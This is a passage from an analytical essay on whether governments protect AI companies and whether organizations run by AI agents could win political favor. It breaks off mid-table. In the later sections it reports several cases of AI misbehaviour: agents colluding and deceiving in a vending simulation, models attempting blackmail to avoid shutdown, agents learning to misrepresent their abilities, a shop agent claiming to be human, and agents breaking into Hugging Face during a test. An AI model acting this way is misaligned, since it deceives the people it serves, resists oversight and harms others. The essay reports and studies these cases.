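The largest government stake is in the chipmaker Intel, which lost $18.8 billion in 2024. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to put $8.9 billion into Intel for 9.9 percent of its shares. Little of the money was new. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), $5.7 billion was grants not yet paid out under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from a program for secure chips. The deal gave Intel the cash sooner and with fewer conditions. The government may also buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its factory business.

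The government's deal with Intel is the closest case on record to a bailout, although Intel was weak rather than insolvent. The government has a paper gain on its stake, which was worth as much as $61 billion at its peak and roughly $41 billion in October 2026. The gain doesn't show that the deal was free of favoritism, because investors may value Intel more highly when they think the government stands behind it.

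Counts of the government's other holdings vary. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count of 41 companies by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. In an October tally republished by the Indian newspaper Mint, the *Wall Street Journal* counted 43 announced deals that involved shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later). Some of those deals had not closed, and one company can sign several. Cato's list also includes holdings other than ordinary shares, such as the government's "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto some decisions.

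Most of these companies have little to do with AI. Only 14 of the 43 deals were in chips, and at least 16 were in metals and other raw materials. The other chip deals are much smaller than Intel's. The stake in GlobalFoundries, for example, is about 2 percent.

The government does not own shares in any leading developer of AI models, but officials have discussed it with OpenAI. In June 2026 Trump confirmed talks about giving the public a share in AI companies, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. OpenAI would donate the shares, and a fund might pay the returns to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a public stake of 50 percent. Mint (2026) described July reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed offering 5 percent and suggested that other AI companies do the same.

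The conservative commentary *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Townhall, 2026) argues that such a stake would lead companies to expect a rescue, because a government would not let a business it partly owned fail. The financial incentive for a rescue is weaker than this argument implies. Suppose a failing company needs $30 billion and its shares would be worth $100 billion after a rescue. A 5 percent stake would then be worth $5 billion, so the government would recover only a sixth of what it spent. The political incentive could be much stronger if millions of households received a yearly payment from the fund.

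Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, is a different case because it is extremely profitable. In November 2026 the White House pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board did. Trump said then that he would have "loved" a government stake in the company but did not want to be sued. *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (EconoTimes, December 1, 2026) reported that White House officials were urging serious consideration of the idea, but that Trump had not raised it with Nvidia or named a size or price. The government already gains from Nvidia's success, because a January 2026 rule entitles it to a share of the proceeds from certain chip sales to China.

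Nvidia was in no danger of failing, so none of this saved it. But Trump said that keeping Huang in charge was essential to staying ahead of China, and a government that believes that would probably find it hard to let the company collapse.

### The "backstop" remark

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company hoped the government would "backstop" the financing of AI chips and data centers. She said a guarantee would lower borrowing costs and let a company borrow more against the same assets. Big banks get much the same benefit when lenders expect the government to rescue them.

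Friar withdrew the remark within hours and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that it should be allowed to fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the United States had at least five major AI developers, and others would replace any that failed.

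These denials did not rule out other kinds of help. About a week earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers, and to offer grants, loans and guarantees to manufacturers that supply the industry. This help would also be open to OpenAI's competitors, so it would favor the whole industry more than any one company.

Sacks's argument is good if a single developer fails because it was badly run, since its customers could switch to a competitor within weeks and the wider damage would be small. The argument is much less reassuring if something hurts all five developers at once, such as a fall in demand for AI, because there may be no healthy competitor for customers to switch to.

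### Contracts and favorable rules

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. These sums are small for companies of this size, and contractors can lose the government's favor. In early 2026 the department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models. Firms close to Indonesia's Suharto also suffered when they lost political favor, though the cause was his fall from power rather than a dispute with the government in office.

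Critics of the administration see a broader pattern. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say in the magazine essay *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, signaled in the summer of 2026 that some data-center debt would not have to meet key requirements. They add that on November 12 the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The White House described this as an update of old rules, but Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer think it is meant to shield AI developers from claims over events such as the July 2026 break-in at the software platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

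A limit on liability would be protection, because a company that doesn't pay for the harm it causes has lower costs than it should. Its value would depend on which incidents it covers. A request to agencies doesn't change the law by itself.

#### The permitting bill

The largest item on the critics' list is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, 2026, and the House by 249 to 176 on December 1. Trump has promised to sign it. The bill speeds up approval of power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other projects, narrows environmental reviews and makes it harder for a president to cancel permits. Blum (2026) notes in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* that the bill is not mainly about data centers, but that a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to building them.

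Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call the bill a covert bailout. Its supporters, who include labor unions, clean energy companies and the fossil fuel industry, expect it to make electricity cheaper and speed up construction of wind and solar power. They also point out that it would make large data centers pay for the power equipment they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the bill, that data centers would pay about $55 billion for transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy.

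The critics' best point is that a data center's bankruptcy could leave a utility and its other customers with unpaid costs. Under the bill, they say, utilities need only obtain "reasonable financial assurances" that they can recover their costs, and the legal owner of a data center is often a shell company with few assets. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and equipment for a data center whose owner fails after paying $200 million. If the assurances cover another $300 million, the utility and its other customers must pay the remaining $500 million, unless someone else takes over the site.

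Households could therefore bear part of the losses from a failed data center, as taxpayers do in a bailout. But they would face that risk without the bill too, and its payment rules may well reduce it. The rest of the bill makes building easier for everyone, including newcomers, whether or not they are in financial trouble. That is not a "covert bailout", though regulators could apply the payment rules in a way that amounts to one if data centers begin to fail.

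Major AI companies avoided public statements about the energy permitting bill, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). Data centers had become unpopular enough in the midterm elections that open industry support might have reduced votes for the bill.

### Political spending on both sides of regulation

The industry has been much more open about its spending on elections. Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025. It is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections but can't give the money to candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it favors a single national approach to AI regulation over separate state laws. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up its own super PACs to support state candidates friendly to the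 industry.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safety rules.

These sums are large for politics but tiny for the industry. Investment in AI will reach almost $1 trillion in 2026, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026), so the $125 million is about 0.01 percent of that. Even a small chance of friendlier rules could justify the spending.

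Companies on either side of the debate over state AI laws could be seeking protection. Opponents would save the cost of complying if the laws were blocked, but so would their smaller rivals. Safety rules can be harder on newcomers, and Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to win regulation that would suit it. There is little evidence for this. California's 2025 safety law, which Anthropic endorsed, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so most newcomers don't face them.

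The industry's spending has not made it popular either. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms, and Blum describes growing public anger at data centers and AI. Candidates the industry backed may still have won individual races that matter to it. The best test would be to repeat Akey's study of close elections with the 2026 results.

### Loans that tie the companies together

Governments are most likely to rescue a company when its failure would bring down others. An AI company's failure has become more likely to do this because many AI companies now finance their own customers.

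Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which promises to buy $30 billion of computing from it. The cloud company then borrows $15 billion to build the data centers. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses its $10 billion investment and most of the $30 billion in sales, and still owes the $15 billion.

The International Monetary Fund examined 14 deals of this general kind made since 2023. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report that the deals involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* (2026) explains that these figures should not be added together because they measure different things. About $320 billion of the debt belongs to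 the companies that received the investments, which are usually the weaker ones.

The borrowing is recent. In October 2025 the IMF's then chief economist said that the AI boom was financed mainly with equity, so a fall in share prices would not necessarily spread to the financial system. But the largest data-center operators now issue 10 percent of all investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 percent in 2024.

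Nvidia also guarantees some of its partners' obligations. According to company filings cited by Horowitz, a conservative commentator who opposes bailouts, it could owe at most $118 billion on these guarantees. That is less than two quarters of Nvidia's current profit, so it could probably pay. But the guarantees would come due when many customers were failing, and Nvidia's profits would be falling then too. Nvidia is in effect providing the backstop that OpenAI's finance chief had hoped to get from the government, and this makes Nvidia itself more important to save.

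The IMF's estimates of the wider damage are modest by the standards of 2008. Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* describes a scenario in which AI investment and profits disappoint, and by 2028 global output is 0.4 percent lower and investment 1.3 percent lower. The IMF warns that debt could make the shock worse, but in its stress test banks remained broadly resilient even when energy prices and inflation also rose.

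### Do creditors expect a rescue?

Some data-center companies are already under severe financial stress. CoreWeave, which rents out computers full of Nvidia chips, had an operating income of $207 million in the third quarter of 2026, about a quarter of the $846 million it paid in net interest, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). A zombie firm's earnings fall short of its interest for years, but CoreWeave is young and still growing quickly. In November its bonds due in 2031 traded at about 74 cents on the dollar.

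If lenders expected the government to save such companies, credit default swaps, which insure against default, would be cheap. *KI-Schulden* (2026), a German report that relies partly on Reuters, gives the yearly price of five-year swaps in late November. The table shows the chance of default that each price implies, using the formula from the discussion of bank borrowing and the common assumption that lenders would lose 60 percent of their money.

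| Company | Yearly price (basis points) | Implied yearly chance of default if nobody expects a rescue | The same if creditors see a 50% chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,314 | 22% | 44% |
| SoftBank (a Japanese investor in OpenAI) | 501 | 8% | 17% |
| Oracle | 356 | 6% | 12% |
| Alphabet (Google's owner) | 94 | 1.6% | 3.1% |

The prices alone can't show which column is right, but they rule out some possibilities. Berndt and colleagues estimated that creditors of the largest US banks saw an 87 percent chance of rescue even after 2008. If CoreWeave's creditors were that confident, insurance against its default would cost at most 780 basis points, even if default within the year were certain. Part of the actual price pays sellers for taking on risk, and few people trade these contracts. But even if that payment made up half the price, creditors as confident as the banks' would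 have to put the chance of default within a year at 84 percent. It is much more likely that CoreWeave's creditors don't count on a rescue.

Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket recently put the chance of CoreWeave going bankrupt by 2029 at 28 percent, while prices for its credit default swaps imply a 68 percent chance of default within five years. Part of the gap is probably due to the extra return swap sellers demand for taking on risk. A company can also default without going bankrupt.

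Prices also suggest that creditors don't expect the government to stand behind AI companies' debts. The interest rates the largest banks paid barely responded to their risk, but *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* reports that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt has more than quadrupled in a year, from under 80 basis points. When Nvidia reinstated Huang with White House support, CoreWeave's shares rose 22 percent in a day. Two days later, the prices of insurance on the debts of CoreWeave, Oracle and Nvidia reached record highs. Those prices should have fallen if creditors had taken the White House's involvement as a sign that it would back the industry's debts.

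Banks that lend to the industry also act as if they could lose money. Horowitz writes that HSBC sold about $300 million of debt from a New Mexico data-center project for roughly 85 cents on the dollar.

Alphabet's low price is not evidence of protection either, since the company held $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. This fits the earlier finding that large companies outside banking can borrow cheaply for reasons other than an expected rescue. The evidence is weakest for the companies a government would be most likely to save. Nvidia is so profitable that its creditors have had little reason to think about a rescue. A record price for insuring its debt is therefore weak evidence of whether they would expect one in a crisis.

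### Would a promise not to rescue AI companies hold?

Politicians on both sides have tried to rule out a bailout in advance. On October 29, 2026, House Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution with 11 colleagues. The resolution (Casar, 2026) opposes rescuing insolvent AI companies with emergency Federal Reserve loans, debt guarantees or share purchases, and affirms that they should go through ordinary bankruptcy. It also opposes special help for financial firms that get into trouble because of AI. According to the Congressional Progressive Caucus's *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026), federal help should go to workers, retirees and low-income communities.

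Democratic Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate. Conservatives such as Horowitz agree on the main point. Horowitz warns that each new government commitment to AI companies will make it harder to let them fail later.

The House resolution would not be binding even if it passed. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. A vote would put members on record and make it more embarrassing for them to support a bailout later. But it would not solve the commitment problem, because members could still change their position in a crisis. The House voted down the bank rescue on September 29, 2008. Share prices plunged that day, and four days later the House passed a revised version.

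Any rescue may go to the industry's lenders instead of the AI companies. A government could let a data-center company go bankrupt, as the US did with General Motors, and still protect the banks and funds that lent to it. The IMF's stress test suggests that banks would not need such help. Less is known about private credit funds, which have lent heavily to the industry and disclose much less about their loans than banks do.

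## Could an organization run by AI agents win the same protection?

People run the AI companies that have sought public contracts and friendlier rules. Organizations run by AI agents might have hardly any employees. Those that exist so far are tiny, and most lose money.

### How close AI-run organizations are

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, let a version of the Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent lost money and at one point claimed to be human. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent for the job.

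Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools for tracking customers and costs, and more machines, including in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. Adding a second agent as its boss helped much less. The boss cut discounts by about 80 percent, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same model and had the same blind spots. They were also ready to sign an onion contract that a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee told them about the law. People still had to stock the shelves and sort out the agents' disputes with customers.

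Andon Labs then tried running a physical shop, Andon Market. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes the agent as effectively the shop's chief executive, because it chooses the products and sets the prices. Early losses were about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting. The agent estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. By September 2026 the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

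It isn't clear how much of the shop the agent runs. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to approve its decisions, and a clerk told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI kept a checklist. Andon Labs legally employs the staff, and its team handles personnel matters. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August the agent dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of the policy it had written.

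Other trials have gone no better. The agent running a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove (Willison, 2026). In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up and launch businesses. Eight of the businesses on its list had each made zero to four sales and lost between $18 and $503. In September Andon Labs opened Pion, the software behind its shops, to other companies through a waiting list. Businesses running on it still lose money, according to the Russian report *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026).

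The trend is more favorable than these results suggest. The French report *Andon Labs lance Pion* describes a simulation in which a model runs vending machines for a year. Every model failed it in late 2024, but one beat the human benchmark by May 2025. By late 2025 the best models ran a real machine at a profit. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, which sells the software, told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better with the machine. He also said that agents now ran real businesses with no human decision-maker, but the reports from the San Francisco shop contradict this.

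Agents do much more inside companies that people still direct. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind that figure, and people supervised the work. But it suggests that an established company could become AI-run gradually, as agents take over its decisions. Such a company would already have customers, lenders and political contacts that a new shop doesn't.

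### Can software legally control a company?

Delaware, where many large US companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be human. The board manages the business or directs those who do, and the bylaws or the board determine who becomes an officer. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible because its owners, called members, can write most of its rules.

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that an LLC with no members would be a useful legal structure for software that does business on its own account. The software would not be a legal person, but it could own property and sign contracts through the company. Bayern argues in *Autonomous Organizations* that this requires no change in the law. LoPucki writes in *Algorithmic entities* that legal scholars agree anyone with the means may legally put an algorithm in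 control of a company. In a longer article, he argues that companies with no human controllers greatly increase the threat from AI.

Some critics expect courts to find a way to block such companies. They argue that Bayern's reading of the statutes strays too far from legal experience, that judges will fear a robot takeover, and that law is meant to promote the rights of humans. Bayern rejects these objections in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), but no court appears to have settled the matter. Under one model statute, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern's argument depends on reading that rule as optional, as he explains in a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019).

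A company's owners can already be hard to identify. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that many states don't require an LLC to disclose its owners, and that companies formed in the United States are currently exempt from reporting them to the federal government. Financial firms, however, must tie transactions to identifiable people. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AI agents would run and humans would have to own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public record would name its owners. It could presumably still seek political favors, but the public would know who profited from them.

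AI can run a company without any of this. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2016) warned that managers and directors might rely so heavily on a useful system that it would be in charge in practice while they kept their titles. This is probably the better arrangement for a company that wants political protection, because human owners can vote, give money and call a minister, and a company without human owners would have nobody to do so.

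### Which political advantages carry over?

Politicians who rescue a firm often talk about the jobs they saved, and an AI-run company would have few to save. Suppose two companies each need $500 million to survive, and the government estimates that each layoff would cost the economy $50,000. One company employs 40,000 people, so its layoffs would cost $2 billion. The other is run by AI and employs 40, so its layoffs would cost $2 million. If jobs were the only consideration, the government would rescue the first company and let the second close.

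But suppose 2,000 hospitals order their supplies through the AI-run company, and each would lose $30,000 a week until it found a replacement. If switching takes two weeks, a closure costs about $120 million and a rescue still isn't worthwhile, but if it takes ten weeks, the cost rises to about $600 million and a rescue becomes worthwhile. The company's protection then depends on how long its customers need to replace it, which would be longer if they had dismissed the staff who used to do the work. Banks and armed forces could become dependent in the same way.

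Many bank rescues rested on this kind of argument, with little mention of bank employees. An AI-run company might also support jobs at its suppliers. But it could face more hostility than a bank, since voters may blame it for not employing people. Data centers were already unpopular by the 2026 midterms.

A government can also save a service without saving the company that provides it. Carillion, a British contractor that worked for hospitals, schools and prisons, collapsed in January 2018. The government refused to bail it out but paid to keep the public services running. This might be easier with an AI-run supplier, because the government would mainly have to take over software and contracts. It would be harder if the agents ran on another company's model and that company was failing too.

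#### Personal ties

In Italy, most firms that employed a local politician got their first tie through an existing employee. A company with few workers would seldom gain a tie this way. If one worker in 500 were a local politician, a firm with 500 workers would have a 63 percent chance of employing at least one, and a firm with five would have a 1 percent chance.

An AI-run company could still seek political connections by hiring a politician. Directors who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator seem to have helped US banks win public capital in 2008. Where the law requires human directors, an AI-run corporation would have at least one board seat to offer someone with that background. A government stake, like those the United States has taken in chipmakers, would connect the company to the government even if it had no employees.

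Contacts built over years of meetings and favors are harder to buy. They belong to a person, who can leave and take them, or fall from power as Suharto did. An AI-run company with one well-connected director would depend on that director more than a company with a hundred well-connected managers depends on any one of them.

#### Donations

An AI-run company could match other companies' political spending more easily than their personal connections. US companies can't give directly to candidates for federal office, but since *Citizens United* they can spend without limit on independent campaigns. A company may also set up a political fund to collect voluntary gifts, mainly from its managers and shareholders. An AI-run company would have few people to ask for such gifts, but it could give as much to a super PAC as any other company with the same profits.

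This might not hold for a company without human owners. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court defended corporate political speech partly by arguing that corporations are associations of citizens, and a company with no members isn't one. Bayern's case for such companies doesn't address this, because his book sets constitutional rights aside.

### Can AI agents do the lobbying?

Lobbying is partly argument, and AI systems now argue very well in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders shifted opinion relative to a chat on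 a non-political subject, and how much further the AI shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

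The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, and the total number of claims predicted this effect better than the number of accurate ones. A company that used AI this way might gain little from telling the truth.

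In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion wore off. When the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

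The setting also differed from lobbying. Paid volunteers spent a median of 14 minutes typing with a stranger, whereas a lobbyist usually deals with officials who hear from the other side, have staff to check claims and often know the lobbyist personally. The AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), and officials generally know a lot. The experiments are better evidence about campaigns aimed at voters than about lobbying. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

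The direct evidence on lobbying is older and more limited. In a 2023 paper, John Nay had an OpenAI model judge whether bills in Congress mattered to particular companies and draft letters to the sponsors. The model's judgments were right about 75 percent of the time, while always answering no would have been right 71 percent of the time. He did not test whether the letters worked. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner came closer by sending about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators, some written by humans and the others by GPT-3, an early language model. The response rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI's emails. In 2019 a student, Max Weiss, submitted about 1,000 computer-written comments to a federal consultation on Medicaid in Idaho, more than half of all the comments it received. None of this shows that AI-written arguments changed a policy.

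#### Cheaper lobbying for everyone

Agents could lower the cost of starting to lobby, which Kerr and colleagues think keeps most firms from lobbying. In the earlier example, a newcomer that stood to gain $200,000 a year from lobbying needed eight years to recover its starting cost. If agents cut the starting cost and the yearly cost to $50,000 each, it would recover the starting cost in four months.

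But human-run rivals could use the same agents. Firms with long-established Washington offices would lose part of their head start, and officials would get many more well-argued letters than they could read. Officials might then rely more on people they already trust, and such relationships are an AI-run company's weakest point.

Agents are also easy to persuade. One Anthropic employee convinced the shop's agent, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the agent's new AI boss. The agent then announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the trial had to step in. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems come from their training to be helpful. A company run by agents this easy to persuade would bargain badly with a ministry.

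### Whose idea would it be?

An AI-run company might seek political influence because its owners told it to, which would be ordinary rent-seeking using cheaper labor. Owners can be expected to try this, since AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on elections. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the most persuasive AI systems could give more power to those who already have the most resources, or to the companies that build the systems, although cheap access could also help small charities and activists.

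The agents might also seek influence on their own because it keeps the organization running, even if the owners never asked for it or would object. The evidence for this is indirect. In a vending simulation with several competing agents, some colluded and behaved deceptively, starting with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic took this into account when it trained Opus 4.8, which deceived less. Collusion is a way to escape competition, so these agents were seeking a kind of protection. But they did so in a simulated market where the goal was to make money, and no government was involved.

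Arbel and colleagues cite Anthropic experiments in which AI models, under the right conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. This comes closer to political influence, since the models put pressure on a person who had power over them. But the researchers had invented the company and built a scenario that left the models few other options. The models were also trying to preserve themselves or their assigned goals rather than keep a business open.

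No published account of the real shops describes an agent courting an official, though Luna applied for a loan and Petersson says that agent-run businesses have passed government labor inspections. Project Vend's agents tended instead to give away refunds and store credit that the business could have used. This is weak evidence that agents would not seek influence, because these agents had no political contacts and little money, and a patient owner covered their losses.

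Many real cases would probably fall between these two possibilities. An owner who tells the agents only to keep the company profitable has neither asked for lobbying nor ruled it out. Arbel and colleagues point out that AI systems develop subgoals of their own and make many decisions that no human reviews. If an agent then hired a former official as a consultant, the accounts would record the fee as an ordinary expense.

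The two motives would be easier to tell apart if the owners told the agents to stop, or if the influence began to cost the owners money. Agents that continued anyway would be acting for the organization's survival or for some goal of their own. No published trial appears to have tested a business agent in either situation.

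## Would selection among AI-run organizations favor political influence over productive growth?

Political influence could spread among AI-run organizations even if few owners or agents sought it. If companies that happen to have influence last longer or grow faster than others, they will make up a growing share of the economy. Whether this would happen depends on how such companies grow, close and copy one another.

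### Three conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 what a population needs for natural selection to occur. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies his conditions to AI systems, and they fit organizations with little change:

- Organizations differ from one another.
- Some of the differences affect how long an organization lasts, how fast it grows or how often others copy it.
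- Organizations pass those differences on, to their own later selves or to other organizations.

Ordinary firms clearly meet the first two conditions. The third is less obvious, because a firm has no offspring and its managers can change course at any time. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that firms nevertheless change slowly. As *Organizational Ecology* summarizes their argument, organizations exist partly because they deliver reliably and can account for their decisions. This requires them to work in much the same way year after year, which makes them hard to change. Change is also risky, since nobody knows what the future will require. Among US car makers between 1885 and 1981, changes to an organization's core raised its risk of failure.

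The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described firms as bundles of routines in their 1982 book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Routines are the settled ways in which a company sets prices, hires people or decides what to research. New employees learn them from existing employees, so the routines continue after individual people leave. A profitable firm grows and applies its routines to more of the industry, and its rivals may imitate them.

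Seeking political influence can be a routine too. American firms that lobby in one year nearly always lobby in the next. The habit also seems to carry over to new firms. Akcigit and colleagues found that in Italian industries where many firms are politically connected, entrants are more likely to have connections than entrants elsewhere. The entrants may be imitating established firms, or firms without connections may be unable to enter. Either way, connections remain common after the original firms have gone.

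### Exact copies or constant redesign?

Human-run companies copy themselves imperfectly. A restaurant chain that opens a new branch has to train new staff, who never work quite like the old ones. A company run by software could copy its instructions, tools and records exactly, in minutes. Because AI systems can be copied exactly, Hendrycks thinks they easily meet the third condition. He points out that even developers who train a new system from scratch reuse earlier designs and data. He also expects AI systems to go through many generations in the time one human generation takes.

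The main reply comes from philosophers Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but treat these as minimum conditions that populations can meet to different degrees. In the clearest biological cases, offspring inherit from a few parents and differ from them only slightly. AI developers, by contrast, borrow from any competitor and may replace a whole system with a new design. The more often they do that, the less one system's success determines what the next one is like. Exact copying doesn't allow selection either if nothing varies. Boudry and Friederich note that Hendrycks doesn't explain whether the variation would come from copying errors or deliberate changes.

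The owner of an AI-run company might replace its underlying model every year, and with it most of how the company works. The company would keep its licenses, public contracts and well-connected director. Political influence would therefore probably persist within a company better than efficiency. But it would spread to other companies less easily, because a copy of the software would include the letters that won over a ministry without the ministry's trust.

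There is also a theoretical argument that redesign would become rarer. Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) prove in *The evolution of inertia* that selection raises the typical resistance to change over time in a closed population, one that no new organizations join. The effect is stronger when organizations are intricate and opaque, as a company run by many AI agents is likely to be. However, the theorem may not apply for long if anyone can quickly start another such company.

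### An experiment with bankrupt agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selection among AI agents works at all. Twenty agents, all running the same Claude model but with different written instructions, answered one arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote cost one unit.

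When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it. The new agent got the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents, which the model had rewritten with some variation. The researchers never told the agents the payment rules or how they were doing. In a third set of runs there was no money, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round.

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
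|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In a market that charged agents for tokens but put no price on accuracy, the agents' arithmetic became much worse. Agents that wrote less also worked less carefully, so selection for short answers also led to wrong ones. By the end of eight of the ten runs, every agent descended from a single founder. Political influence could spread in the same indirect way. If large companies with long contracts survive best, and such companies also tend to have political connections, selection for size would spread those connections too.

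The result is a demonstration more than a forecast, because the researchers built the copying into the experiment. Accuracy also rose when they replaced agents at random. That rise was not statistically reliable, but the model may tend to write more careful instructions even without selection. In the market that charged for tokens, the average agent was still losing 60 units a round after selection, at 160 tokens an answer.

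An experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues cite comes closer to politics. Ying and others (2026) let agents rewrite their own instructions while bidding for contracts. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Each agent learned for itself, and agents that lost bids were not replaced.

Selection can also act on the agents inside a company. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats these agents as units that copy themselves and are selected for accurate predictions and profit, while the companies compete with one another. If grants were the largest source of income, an owner who kept copying whichever agent brought in the most money would spread skill at winning grants. Existing AI-run shops face little of this pressure because Andon Labs covers their losses.

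### When does entrenchment spread?

A simple model shows what would decide the outcome. Suppose an economy has two types of company. Productive ones grow quickly but often close. Entrenched ones, which survive mainly because of protection, hardly grow but seldom close. The total size of each type, measured in sales for example, changes every year by its growth rate minus its exit hazard:

| | Productive | Entrenched |
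|---|---|---|
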